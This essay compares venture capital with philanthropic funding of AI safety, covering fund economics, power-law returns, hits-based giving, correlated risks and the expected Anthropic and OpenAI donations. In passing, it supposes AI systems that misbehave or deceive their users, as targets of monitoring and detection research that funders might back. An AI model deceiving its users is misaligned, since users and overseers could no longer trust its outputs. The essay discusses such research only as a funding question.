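# What venture capital can teach philanthropic funders of AI safety, and where the comparison fails

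## How venture funds and AI safety funders work

Venture capital is investment in young, risky companies in exchange for shares. The investor turns those shares into cash if another firm buys the company or the company lists on a stock market. AI safety is the field of research, policy work and training that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. AI companies do some of this work. Nonprofits and universities do much of the rest, relying on grants from wealthy individuals and the organisations that spend money on their behalf.

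Venture funds and AI safety funders both back small teams with short records, on little information, and expect many of them to disappoint. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, compares nonprofit grantmakers to venture capitalists because both bet on a mix of idea and team. The comparison is older than AI safety (a "venture philanthropy" movement took it up in the 1990s). It has become more pressing in 2026 because Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies behind Claude and ChatGPT, have created fortunes that could multiply the AI safety field's budget. Whether the field's funders should copy venture capital depends on what makes the venture system work for investors, which is easiest to see by tracing where the money goes.

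### A dollar in a venture fund

Pension funds, university endowments and rich families commit a sum to a venture fund, usually for about ten years. These investors, called limited partners, choose the general partners who run the fund and leave the choice of companies to them. The general partners call in the money as they find companies worth investing in.

A venture fund's general partners charge a yearly fee, traditionally around 2% of the money committed, which pays for salaries and the search for companies. In a $100 million fund, a flat 2% fee over ten years would use up $20 million, leaving $80 million to invest, though many funds lower the fee in later years.

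Suppose the partners spend $1 million on a tenth of a new company in its seed round, the first sale of shares to professional investors. If the company does well, it raises larger rounds later, each at a newly negotiated price. Every round creates new shares, so the earlier owners hold a smaller fraction of what they hope is a more valuable business. If three later rounds each sell a fifth of the company to new investors, the fund's 10% shrinks to about 5.1%. The fund can also buy more shares in later rounds. Further money for a project that has already received some is called follow-on funding.

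The fund gets cash back only at the exit, when it sells its shares through a sale of the company or a stock-market listing. If a buyer pays $1 billion for the company, the fund's 5.1% brings in about $51 million. If the company goes bankrupt, the fund loses only its $1 million, because the law caps shareholders' losses at what they invested, a rule called limited liability.

Investors judge such a purchase by its expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by probability. A share with a 5% chance of returning $51 million and a 95% chance of returning nothing has an expected value of $2.55 million, so $1 million is a good price for it even though the company will probably fail.

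Suppose the fund's exits bring in a total of $300 million. The limited partners first recover their $100 million. The general partners then keep a share of the remaining $200 million, typically 20%, or $40 million. The limited partners end up with $260 million, and the general partners use this record to raise their next fund from them. A firm that loses its investors' money will struggle to raise another. Both the general partners' share of the profit and their next fund ultimately depend on what outside buyers pay for the fund's stakes. Those exits can take most of a decade, and until then the partners have to rely on paper values from the latest funding rounds.

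Anthropic went through the late part of this sequence in one year. Investors valued it at $380 billion in February 2026, and Fortune (2026) put its valuation at $965 billion in June. In November it went public and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

### A dollar in an AI safety grant

The largest donor in AI safety is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It gives through Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), whose staff look for projects and recommend grants.

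An AI safety grantmaker might publish a request for proposals, which can bring in 500 projects. Grantmakers also look for projects at conferences, or think of an organisation that ought to exist and search for someone to start it. Then they have to judge the plan and the people. According to 80,000 Hours, this is less quantitative in AI safety than in some other areas of philanthropy, and grantmakers mostly combine rules of thumb, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and the results of similar past grants. They speak to people who have worked with the applicant, since applicants have a reason to present themselves well. They may restrict the money to part of the work or promise more if the project reaches certain milestones. A senior colleague or the donor usually has to approve the grant.

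The grantee then spends the money on salaries, computing time, or rent. If things go well, the work also produces something useful to other people. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives the example of Cybench, a set of tests that Percy Liang at Stanford University created with Coefficient's support. Testers now use Cybench, without paying Coefficient, to check whether new AI models pose cybersecurity risks before their release. The grantmaker stays in touch with the grantee, perhaps once a year or every other week, but it has no shares to sell in an exit and gets no money back, so the next grant must also come from the donor's fortune.

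Coefficient's list of past successes includes Theorem, which develops ways to prove that AI-written code is correct. Theorem began as a research nonprofit and is now a startup backed by Y Combinator, a firm that gives young companies money and advice in exchange for shares. If Theorem someday sells for a large sum, its shareholders will receive the proceeds, but a gift to the original nonprofit would not entitle the donor to any of the money.

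Grants return no cash, so a grantmaker's next budget depends on whether the donor still has confidence in the work and still cares about the same causes. Even a long relationship offers limited protection. For example, Good Ventures stopped funding some of Coefficient's areas of work when Coefficient was still called Open Philanthropy.

A grantmaker has to estimate a grant's counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happened with the grant and what would have happened without it. If another donor would have paid for the same conference a week later, the grant only secured the funding a week sooner and freed the other donor's money, however good the conference was. Venture investors can mostly skip this question, because a fund that owns 5% of a successful company collects its 5% even if ten other funds would have bought the same shares.

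### The main funders at the end of 2026

Coefficient is by far the largest AI safety funder. According to an 80,000 Hours guide, it gave over $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026. All donors together gave around $9 million in 2017. The 2025 figure is not public and is best read as Coefficient's own claim, because Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours and shared the number with the guide's author, a former Coefficient employee. Across all causes, Coefficient had given over $6 billion by mid-2026 according to the same guide, but the figure is more than $8 billion since 2014 in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, a November Associated Press story carried by KSL. More than half of the smaller total went to causes other than AI safety.

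Several smaller funders work alongside it:

- The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on the advice of panels of recommenders.
- Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs funds that pool their money.
- Manifund is a website on which donors back projects in public. It also does regranting, which means giving chosen individuals a budget from which they make grants at their own discretion.
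- The Transformative AI Fund is the newest. EA Funds launched it as the Long-Term Future Fund, long a source of small grants to individuals and new projects, closed.
- The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund also pools donors' money. Coefficient credits it with backing technical safety work at a time when Coefficient itself was slow to do so.

80,000 Hours writes that no other AI safety grantmaker comes close to Coefficient in size, and cites an estimate that Coefficient supplied well over half of the field's funding through 2024. Coefficient estimates that climate philanthropy totaled about $9–15 billion in 2023, roughly 20 times what AI safety received in 2024, which implies $450–750 million for AI safety. If Coefficient also supplied more than half of the funding in 2024 alone, all other funders together gave less than about $375 million that year, and possibly much less.

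A startup founder whom one venture firm turns down can try dozens of others with similar money, but for many AI safety projects a refusal from Coefficient closes off the largest source of funding and leaves few alternatives. Coefficient asks for more independent funders who could correct its blind spots. It also says it can typically point outside donors to grants that are 2–5 times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety. That ratio is Coefficient's own judgement, but there are plausible reasons for it. A conservative policy group gains more from a visibly conservative donor than from Good Ventures, and a group working on European policy gains from European money. Many grantees also don't want a single funder to supply most of their budget, so a dollar from a new donor can let them accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures.

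### The money expected from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's shares, offered at $83, began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), that price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion on the shares then outstanding. The fully diluted valuation, which includes shares the company may still have to issue, was about $1.5 trillion. OpenAI has not listed. Garfinkle (2026) reported the delay in September in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. In November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it likely that the company would be ready in 2027, according to UA.News' *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*.

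Anthropic's seven co-founders have made the most famous promise, pledging 80% of their stakes to philanthropy. The pledge was worth about $37.8 billion at the February valuation of $380 billion. In October, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, put it at $79.4 billion, using the latest private share price. At the listing price it was worth $112 billion. Its value nearly tripled in nine months while its terms stayed the same, and a fall in the share price would shrink it just as easily. The pledge is also not binding, and the company's own filing, quoted by Canelakes (2026) in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not yet settled on timing, amounts or recipients.

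Anthropic's employees have separately pledged shares, which the company matches with shares of its own, and Anthropic has set up a Public Benefit Fund. At OpenAI, the money is in the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports the foundation's wealth and the much smaller amount it gives. The amounts below are based on different share prices and dates, so adding them together would not produce a meaningful total.

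| Pool | Estimated size | What holds it back | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic co-founders' pledge | $112 billion at $83 a share | Not legally binding; founders may have to wait up to 365 days to sell, though some shares could come free after about 180 | Canelakes |
| Anthropic employees' pledged shares | About $23 billion at $95 a share | Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 | Canelakes |
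| Anthropic's match of those shares | About $53 billion at $95 a share | Depends on the employees' pledges | Canelakes |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $74 billion at $87.64 a share | Anthropic owns the fund and has announced no timetable for paying out | Canelakes |
| OpenAI Foundation | About $167 billion at the end of 2025 | Wealth consists of OpenAI shares and rights to shares; grants in 2025 came to about $41 million | EconoTimes |

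These companies have paid out or firmly committed far less, and little of it is for AI safety. Canelakes lists Anthropic commitments of $50 million for Bay Area nonprofits, $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers in nonprofits. The commitment closest to AI safety is $40 million for Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, but Canelakes classes that as policy spending. The OpenAI Foundation names "AI Resilience" as one of three initial priority programmes, alongside life sciences.

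How much money will reach AI safety is therefore mostly guesswork. The most widely used estimate comes from Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe. As 80,000 Hours reports it, Anthropic staff and the OpenAI Foundation would give $37–100 billion a year to all causes once both companies are public. 80,000 Hours adds that AI safety could then receive about $5 billion a year, which equals its upper estimate of all philanthropic spending on the field up to mid-2026. That would be between 5% and 14% of Ransohoff's total. Such a share is plausible because many people at both companies worry about the risks, but no pledge guarantees it. Global health and animal welfare charities are also seeking money from these donors, and at least one Anthropic co-founder plans to give to a US government savings programme for children, according to the Treasury Secretary.

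Past giving by technology executives is some reason for caution too. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few of them have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects more urgency from AI donors. Employees may also put their shares into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts with no annual payout requirement, where the money can stay for years. The field has few grantmakers to decide where to send the money that does arrive. A sensible funder in December 2026 would plan for a large increase in funding that might begin in spring 2027, but would avoid commitments that only make sense if it comes.

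### Three differences

**Effects on outsiders.** An externality is a gain or loss that falls on people outside a deal, such as factory smoke that dirties the neighbours' washing. A venture fund profits when its shares in a company rise in price, so it has no financial reason to count a benefit to strangers unless the company can charge for it. AI safety funders mostly pay for benefits that go to strangers in this way, without charge. If Cybench helps someone catch a dangerous model before release, it protects people who never bought anything from Stanford or Coefficient.

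**Outcomes worse than zero.** The fund in the example above could lose at most the $1 million it invested, but a grant can do damage well beyond its own cost. Grantmakers have told 80,000 Hours that they regret paying for advocacy that provoked a political backlash, and for poor research that discredited a promising approach. If a grant has the same 5% chance of a $51 million gain but also a 10% chance of doing $30 million in harm to the public, its expected value drops from $2.55 million to minus $450,000, before subtracting the cost of the grant.

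When a venture fund exits an investment, a buyer with money at stake decides what the company is worth, and the general partners cannot dispute the price. Nobody buys finished AI safety projects, so a donor has to rely on the grantmaker's account of what a project achieved and what would have happened without it, often years later and with no agreed unit of measurement. A grantmaker with poor judgement might therefore keep a donor's trust for a long time, and might never find out that the judgement was poor.

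## Portfolios in which a few successes pay for many failures

A venture fund can lose money on most of its investments and still do well. Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of 20 companies. Ten go bankrupt and return nothing. Seven return the $1 million invested, which investors write as 1x. Two return 5x, and one returns 40x. The fund gets back $57 million on its $20 million, or 2.85x, and $40 million of that comes from a single company. If that company had also failed, the fund would have lost money, with a return of only 0.85x.

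Avoiding failures would have helped this fund only a little. If five of the ten bankrupt companies had instead returned 1x, the fund's result would have risen from 2.85x to 3.1x. If the best company had gone bankrupt too, the result would have fallen to 0.85x. Venture investors therefore tend to worry more about turning down a great company than about investing in a bad one.

Grantmakers who want to copy this attitude need some reason to think that grants vary in value as much as startups do. If the best grant does only three times as much good as a typical one, it can't make up for many failures.

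### The power law

A power law is a distribution in which a few very large outcomes make up most of the total. In its simplest form, the chance that an outcome X is larger than some value x is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^a, for any x of at least m.

Here m is the smallest possible outcome, and a determines how quickly larger outcomes become rare. If a is 2, one outcome in 100 is larger than 10 times m, and one in 10,000 is larger than 100 times m. If a is 1, the proportions are one in 10 and one in 100.

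The mean is am/(a − 1) as long as a is above 1. At a = 2, outcomes that are ten times larger are a hundred times rarer, so very large outcomes add little to the average. At a = 1, they are only ten times rarer, so outcomes between 100m and 1,000m add as much to the average as those between 10m and 100m. Each further tenfold band adds the same amount again, which makes the mean infinite. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is already infinite when a falls to 2, because squaring makes an outcome ten times larger count about a hundred times as much.

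| a | Mean | Variance | Chance of an outcome above 10m | Share of the total from the top 1% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5m | 0.75m² | 0.1% | 5% |
| 2 | 2m | Infinite | 1% | 10% |
| 1.3 | 4.3m | Infinite | 5% | 35% |
| 1.1 | 11m | Infinite | 8% | 66% |
| 1 | Infinite | Infinite | 10% | No fixed share |

When a is between 1 and 2, the mean return is finite, but an investor's average can easily end up far from it. If the variance were finite, making a portfolio four times as large would typically halve its distance from the true mean, but when a = 1.3, halving that distance takes about 20 times as many investments. When a is 1 or less, there is no finite mean, and a portfolio's average result tends to climb as the portfolio grows, because each extra investment is another chance at an outcome far larger than all the earlier ones.

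No company can be worth more than the world economy, so investment returns can't have an infinite mean, although the formula might still fit the range of returns that investors see in practice. The formula also excludes outcomes below zero, which some grants have.

### What venture investors have earned

Horsley Bridge, a firm that invests in venture funds, gave the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz anonymous data on just over 7,000 investments those funds made between 1985 and 2014. According to Evans, in *In praise of failure*, around half of the investments lost money, while about 6% returned at least 10x and produced 60% of all returns. *Performance Data and the 'Babe Ruth' Effect in Venture Capital* (Dixon, 2015) reports that this 6% received only 4.5% of the money invested.

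Dixon also compared funds by their overall results. The investments that returned more than 10x averaged around 20x in good funds and almost 70x in great ones. Part of this gap comes from sorting funds by their results, because one enormous success puts a fund among the great ones whether its partners were skilled or lucky. More surprisingly, the great funds lost money on a larger share of their investments than the good funds did. That fits the idea that the best investors take more risk, but it doesn't show that an ordinary investor would do better by taking more.

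Correlation Ventures, which uses an algorithm to help choose its investments, found even more failures. According to the biotech investing blog LifeSciVC, the firm's sample was 21,640 financings of US companies between 2004 and 2013, all in companies that had since been sold, listed on a stock market or gone out of business. *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think* (Levine, 2014) reports that 65% of these financings returned less than the money invested and only 4% returned 10x or more. Levine contrasts this with the venture capitalists' rule of thumb that a third of investments fail, a third return the money and a third do well. His follow-up reached the conclusion in its title, *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven't Changed Much* (Levine, 2019).

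At Correlation's rates, funds with 20 investments would have an average of 0.8 successes of 10x. If outcomes were independent, about 44% of such funds would have none. Levine calculated that an average $100 million fund of this kind would get back about $206 million before fees, or roughly 10% a year, which he considered mediocre for the risk. The sample counts financings rather than companies, so a company that raised money four times before going bankrupt can appear as four failures.

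AngelList, which runs an online platform for investing in startups, has tested the power law on its own data. Othman (2020), in *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital*, took 1,808 early investments made through the platform, valued as of June 2019, and fitted a power law to those that had gained value. Othman estimated an exponent, α, of about 2.3, which is equivalent to an a of about 1.3 because α is one larger than the a used above. Reaction Wheel (2015), an investing blog, lists almost the same exponent for the populations of US cities. Othman also tried a log-normal distribution, which results when a company's value rises or falls by random percentages. It fitted the smaller returns well but implied that an investment as good as the platform's best, at over 100x, was virtually impossible.

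Many of AngelList's returns were still paper values from the latest funding round. Such values can also mislead because some companies are repriced more often than others. *The Risk and Return of Venture Capital* (Cochrane, 2004) points out that outsiders see a return mainly when a company raises money again, goes public or is bought, which happens more often to successful companies. Correcting for this cut the paper's estimate of the mean log return (the average of the logarithms of the returns) from 108% to 15%.

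The concentration of returns has limits. Cambridge Associates' *Venture Capital Disrupts Itself* examines the 100 investments with the largest gains in each year, using data up to 2014. Those outside the top ten returned an average of 8.5 times the money invested. A fund can therefore do well without owning one of the year's top ten investments, though every investment in this sample was a big winner.

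All the samples support the view that around half or more of venture investments lose money and a few percent produce most of the gains. They are less useful for estimating the exact value of a, which depends on the rarest outcomes and therefore on very few companies.

### Many small bets or a few chosen ones

If a handful of companies produce most of the returns, an investor could search hard for those companies or buy a little of everything. Peter Thiel, who turned about $500,000 of Facebook shares into around $1.1 billion, recommends searching and suggests holding only seven or eight companies that might each return ten times the investment.

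AngelList's *Startup Growth and Venture Returns* (Othman 2019) advises seed investors to invest in every credible deal. In its simulations of ten-year periods, fewer than 10% of investors beat a portfolio of all the deals, even when they had some skill at choosing. Othman thought that seed returns followed a power law with a tail exponent (*a*) below 1. In an interview with Kauffman Fellows, a training programme for venture investors, he explained that picking more investments at random raises the expected return under this distribution, but leaves it unchanged under almost any other.

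His 2020 estimate of 1.3 is on the other side of that line, which changes the argument. Othman drew random portfolios of ten investments from the 1,808 and compared them with the whole set. The whole set beat 66% of the portfolios before fees and 74% after fees, because most ten-company portfolios miss the big winners. But a few do extraordinarily well (the best of 50,000 draws typically returned around 19x), which brings the average return of the random portfolios, before fees, up to that of the whole set. Buying everything therefore improves the typical investor's result without raising the expected return. That is a good reason to diversify for someone saving for retirement, but a much weaker one for a donor who only cares about the average.

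Results from real portfolios are consistent with AngelList's advice but don't prove it right. In *How Portfolio Size Affects Early-Stage Venture Returns*, Koh and Othman (2020) studied 10,665 investors on the platform. Those with at most five investments typically earned 0% a year, and those with more than five typically earned 9.1%. Each additional company was associated with an increase of about 0.09 percentage points in typical annual returns. Koh and Othman acknowledge that this may be because good investors have the money and desire to make many investments. AngelList also sells funds that invest broadly, so it benefits if people believe the result.

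*VCs should make more bets* (Walker, 2025) describes a model by Dan Gray of the valuation company Equidam. The model compares splitting $40 million among 20 companies, at $2 million each, with splitting it among 100, at $400,000 each. The 100-company portfolio does better except among the top 5% of funds. Walker, who works at the share-records company Carta, isn't fully convinced, because the model needs many assumptions and leaves out the time that partners can spend with each founder.

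In *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018) explain why many investors moved toward small bets. Cloud computing made some kinds of company much cheaper to start. Investors responded by giving a little money and little supervision to more startups and abandoning more of them, an approach known as "spray and pray". It suits businesses in which a cheap first trial reveals a lot about future prospects, but the economists argue that it drew money away from complex technologies in which early trials cost more and reveal less. Some AI safety projects, such as a small test of whether a monitoring method catches a misbehaving model, resemble those businesses, while a ten-year effort to change international law looks more like the complex technologies.

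There are also practical objections to buying everything:

- Investors can't always buy. A founder of AngelList, writing for Spearhead, warns that exclusion from a deal is a sign that it may be a winner. The chance that the company becomes big might then be one in five instead of one in 100. An investor who accepts whatever is available ends up with too many of the companies that others rejected.
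- The investor Tyler Tringas points out that AngelList's data aren't neutral, because the platform attracts the sort of startup that aims for an enormous outcome.
- The 2019 report itself, in a passage quoted by the OC Startup Council, warns that an investor who funded everybody would bring many new money-losing ventures into existence. It recommends funding everything above a minimum threshold.

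Othman (2025) argues in *Are "Consensus" Seed Rounds Better?* that below that quality threshold, startups' prospects fall faster than their share prices, so broad investing no longer makes sense. Above it, choosing among startups is hard. Among more than 6,000 startups that first raised money between 2015 and 2021, he found no clear link between the price of the first round and the chance of a 10x return. *The Truth About Check Sizing* (Othman, 2025) also found no consistent skill at deciding which startups should get larger sums.

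The threshold is probably the most useful part of this dispute for grantmakers. Investors can buy shares in a weak startup at a lower price, but a weak research project costs as much in salaries as a strong one, so a funder that accepts nearly every applicant will waste more than an investor who does the same. The fear of missing a winner applies only partly to donors. An investor who misses the next Uber earns nothing from it, but a donor who misses an excellent project loses nothing if another donor funds it. The fear makes most sense for projects that only one funder would consider, which are common in AI safety.

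### Hits-based giving

Hits-based giving means funding projects, most of which will fail, in the expectation that a few large successes will justify the whole portfolio. Holden Karnofsky made the case for it in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient). He treats a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths as equally good as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000, since both prevent 500 deaths on average. Open Philanthropy was willing to back projects with a more than 90% chance of failure if the possible gain was large enough.

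Karnofsky gives three reasons to expect that the best grants will often be risky. The first is historical. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research on crop yields that helped start the Green Revolution, which people often credit with saving over a billion lives. Katharine McCormick paid for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors in the United States funded legal groups for years, though they could not predict success, and changed how the legal profession works. Karnofsky chose these cases for the size of their effects and leaves open whether the effects were good.

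His second reason is comparative advantage. Philanthropists have less money than governments or investors, but they don't have to make a profit or persuade voters, so they can fund early, strange or very slow work that the others can't justify. Finally, he cites venture capital as proof that a portfolio of mostly failures can succeed, and argues that the approach suits donors even better because they don't need to make a profit.

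From this he derives a list of things that Open Philanthropy does not do, which he calls "anti-principles". It doesn't:

- require strong evidence before it funds something
- seek a high probability of success
- defer to experts or conventional wisdom
- avoid controversy
- expect to justify every grant fully in writing
- put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest and intellectual bubbles
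- avoid looking overconfident and underinformed.

He reaches all of them by the same test. A funder looking for hits should probably drop any rule that would have systematically ruled out something like the Green Revolution.

The test is incomplete because it counts only the hits a rule would have blocked. A demand for evidence might have blocked the Green Revolution, but it would also have blocked a great many bad ideas, and most ideas that lack evidence and expert support lack them for good reason. Karnofsky partly answers this. He wants staff to know a field deeply, seek out the best counterarguments and consider the worst plausible case, and he thinks it would be a bad sign if no expert at all agreed. But these safeguards depend on the judgement of the same people the discarded rules would have constrained. He says he was friends, and shared a house, with people who had similar interests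 in giving, and that excluding friends from advising him or applying for money would mean giving up too much.

The historical cases also suffer from survivorship bias, because failures are less visible than successes. Karnofsky acknowledges this in a footnote, but replies that he didn't pick his examples from a huge number of possibilities, since Rockefeller, McCormick and the others would have been on a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists even before their famous gifts. That helps, but even a few donors can make a very large number of grants. A donor choosing grants today needs to know how likely a portfolio is to contain a success like the Green Revolution, which would make it look excellent despite hundreds of failures. The donor can't estimate that likelihood from success stories alone. In venture capital, Cochrane could estimate how much the missing failures had inflated returns,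 and the correction was enormous.

Coefficient Giving's current account, *Hits-Based Giving*, keeps the expected-value example and most of the argument but is more cautious. Coefficient now suspects that its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and it says that failed bets can have real downsides. It treats both as practical reasons to prefer a safer grant even when a riskier one has a higher estimated value. In Karnofsky's example, if the true chance of preventing 5,000 deaths is 5% instead of 10%, the risky grant prevents 250 deaths on average, while the safe one still prevents 500. An error of five percentage points is easy to make and nearly impossible to detect from a few grants.

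Coefficient also asks more of grantees than the anti-principles might suggest. It won't fund a project if it can't tell what success would look like. It expects many grants to perform about as well as predicted, some to have no effect, and a few to do a disproportionate share of the good.

Coefficient names three of its own hits. It began funding David Baker's protein design laboratory in 2017, seven years before Baker shared a Nobel Prize. It was the first major funder of the "Yes In My Backyard" movement for more housing. It also backed campaigns that won promises from over 2,700 companies to stop using eggs from caged hens. Coefficient also lists grants that haven't delivered. Its work on gene drives (genetic changes that spread through wild mosquito populations) has advanced the science but not yet saved lives. Its advocacy for pandemic preparedness after COVID-19 had early momentum,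 but most of the proposed government money never came. Many of its science grants ended without moving their field forward.

This list is more useful than a collection of famous successes because it includes the same funder's misses. But the funder chose the examples, and the list doesn't include a count of all its grants or an estimate of what each achieved. None of the hits or misses is in AI safety.

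### How unequal are charitable projects?

*Grantmaking has similar data on returns, but much less of it.* The Effective Altruism Forum post *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* applies venture capital ideas to giving and gathers the main evidence. Its strongest support comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who analysed cost-effectiveness estimates for global health programmes and found that the best did about 60 times as much good per dollar as the median. The post likens this to the 70x returns of the best venture investments.

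The two numbers measure different things, however. Ord compared kinds of programme whose effects researchers had already estimated, so a donor who trusts the estimates can pick the best programme and expect it to work. Venture investors can't see in advance how their returns will differ. Donors have reason to accept many failures only if they face the same uncertainty, while differences they can see in advance are a reason to choose carefully. Errors in the estimates also exaggerate the gap between programmes, since a programme often ranks first partly because its effect was overestimated.

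Brian Tomasik, a writer on ethics and charity, doubts that most charities differ by more than a factor of 10 to 100. According to the post, he argues that charities have many indirect effects that are hard to model but could make up most of their value. Outstanding opportunities are also rare, and another donor might have funded them anyway, which would reduce the difference a grant makes. A tenfold difference would still be large enough to make choosing worthwhile, but it leaves less room for failure. If a hit does ten times as much good as the best reliable grant and nine out of ten attempts achieve nothing, the risky portfolio does no more good than ten such reliable grants would.

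The most direct test in the post is a 2018 comparison by the research group Rethink Priorities of vaccine research with donations to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. Assuming that vaccines reach 60% of people, research on the smallpox, malaria and rotavirus vaccines was only about twice as cost-effective as bednets. Assuming full eradication, smallpox vaccine research was up to 30 times as cost-effective. Four of the seven vaccines did considerably worse than bednets, and a widely used Ebola vaccine was 40 times less cost-effective at 60% coverage. The results are close enough that different assumptions could reverse them.

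This is a serious challenge to hits-based giving in global health, where donors can instead fund bednets, which are cheap and well tested. AI safety has no equivalent, so a donor committed to the field has to choose among uncertain projects, none of which has a measured effect per dollar. Donors who are open to other causes can still buy bednets, and should ask whether a risky AI safety grant is better.

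There is some reason to expect very unequal results in AI safety anyway. A new safety technique is valuable only if it works, AI companies adopt it, and the problem it prevents would otherwise have done serious damage. When success depends on several conditions, most projects miss at least one and a few meet them all. That would make results unequal, but it doesn't imply a power law with an exponent near 1, and nobody has a record of AI safety outcomes comparable to Horsley Bridge's 7,000 investments. A funder can reasonably expect a few grants to do most of the good, but has no basis for deciding that, say, 90% of grants should fail.

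### What diversification is for

Investors diversify to avoid ruin. If one investment in 25 returns 10x, the Correlation Ventures rate, and outcomes are independent, a person with ten investments has about a 66% chance of having no 10x return, while a person with 100 has less than a 2% chance. The person with ten might lose most of their savings, which would hurt more than an equally large gain would please them. Fund managers have a similar problem, because investors considering their next fund can't easily tell bad luck from bad management.

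*How to Think About Risk in Philanthropy* (Brest and Wolfson, 2020) explains that donors are in a different position. A fourth hamburger is less enjoyable than the first, but saving a fourth life is worth as much as saving the first. The paper describes a foundation with $10 million to spend on Ebola. The foundation can buy protective suits that will certainly save 50,000 people, or fund vaccine research that has a 10% chance of saving a million. The research saves 100,000 people on average, so a donor who wants to save as many lives as possible should choose it, even though it will probably save nobody. Economists call a donor who considers only the average "risk-neutral". Other foundations and governments are also working on Ebola, and their different approaches reduce the risk for society.

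Brest and Wolfson allow some exceptions. A foundation may want to survive because its staff have rare expertise, and its managers may fear blame for a reasonable bet that failed. The second exception protects the managers more than the people the foundation is trying to help.

A small donor to AI safety can follow this advice almost literally, perhaps by putting a whole year's giving into the one project that looks best. Coefficient is too large to rely on other funders in the same way, because if its judgement is wrong, most of the field's portfolio is wrong. It also has to spread its grants because the tenth million dollars given to a small team usually achieves less than the first.

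Making many grants doesn't protect a funder if they all fail for the same reason. Venture funds had this problem in the dotcom crash, and Evans notes that the funds that failed outright were concentrated in that period. AI safety projects often share assumptions about when very capable AI will arrive, how developers will build it, and whether they will listen to safety researchers. If the crucial decisions come before newly trained researchers are ready, for example, every course that trains them will be of little use, however well it is run.

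Suppose a funder backs 20 projects, each with a 10% chance of success. If the projects are independent, the chance that all 20 fail is about 12%. Now suppose they all depend on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each project has a 20% chance of success, and if it is false, none can succeed. Each project still has a 10% chance overall, so the average number of successes is still two, but the chance that all 20 fail rises to about 51%. Adding another 80 projects that depend on the same assumption would only lower the chance of total failure to 50%.

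A large funder of AI safety should care whether its grants rest on the same assumptions, even if it is risk-neutral about individual grants. Grants that share an assumption are more likely to fail together. This doesn't change the average number of successes, but in AI safety the first success is often worth more than the next. If one team finds a reliable way to detect when an AI system is deceiving its users, a second method is useful but adds less. The funder could write down which assumption, if false, would make each grant worthless, and limit how much of the budget depends on any one assumption.

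New donors would help most if they disagreed with the existing ones. Many of the donors whose fortunes are now expected to come from Anthropic have worked there and may share the company's view of the future, so they may decide less independently than the same number of unrelated donors would. Much of their wealth also depends on Anthropic's share price, so their budgets could shrink together.

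## Deciding fast

A venture investor who hesitates over a promising company may lose it to another firm, so investors have a reason to hurry. Donors have a reason to wait, since another donor may fund a promising project in the meantime, leaving them free to spend their money on something else.

### Races and standoffs

A venture firm that wants to invest in a company sends the founders a term sheet, which summarizes the conditions of its offer. Economists surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms between November 2015 and March 2016 and found that firms sent 1.7 term sheets for each deal they closed. Some of the deals that didn't close failed over legal details, and others went to rival firms. Firms occasionally send a term sheet before they have formally checked the company, to stop a rival from investing first.

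Manifund calls the donors' version "funder chicken": each funder holds on to its money in the hope that another will pay. Game theorists know this as the volunteer's dilemma, and a small model shows how bad it can get. Suppose n donors each think a project is worth v times its cost, and each is equally happy with the result whoever pays. Counting in units of the project's cost, a donor who pays gains v − 1. A donor who waits gains v if at least one of the others pays, and nothing if they all wait too. Paying and waiting are equally attractive when

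v(1 − q^(n−1)) = v − 1, which means q^(n−1) = 1/v,

where q is the chance that any one donor waits. If the project is worth twice its cost and there are two donors, each waits half the time, and the chance that nobody pays is 25%. With ten donors, each waits about 93% of the time, and the chance that nobody pays rises to 46%.

In this model, adding donors makes the standoff worse because they all agree about the project and can't talk to each other. Real donors do talk, and they often disagree about which projects are good, so a donor may be the only one who likes a project and have nobody to wait for.

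When AI safety funders wait for another funder to decide, it is usually Coefficient. A small funder that expects Coefficient to pay for a project eventually may prefer to spend its money elsewhere, and at least one recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund has reportedly reasoned this way. This reasoning is fine if Coefficient decides next week, but if Coefficient takes six months, the small funder gives up the counterfactual impact of paying for six months of work in the meantime.

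### How long decisions take

In the survey of venture capitalists, the average deal took 83 days to close. On average, firms spent 118 hours investigating a company and called ten references. Investors in young companies took 73 days and spent 81 hours. The figures are the investors' own estimates, and successful firms were probably more likely to answer, but the figures don't suggest that venture capitalists typically decide after one good meeting.

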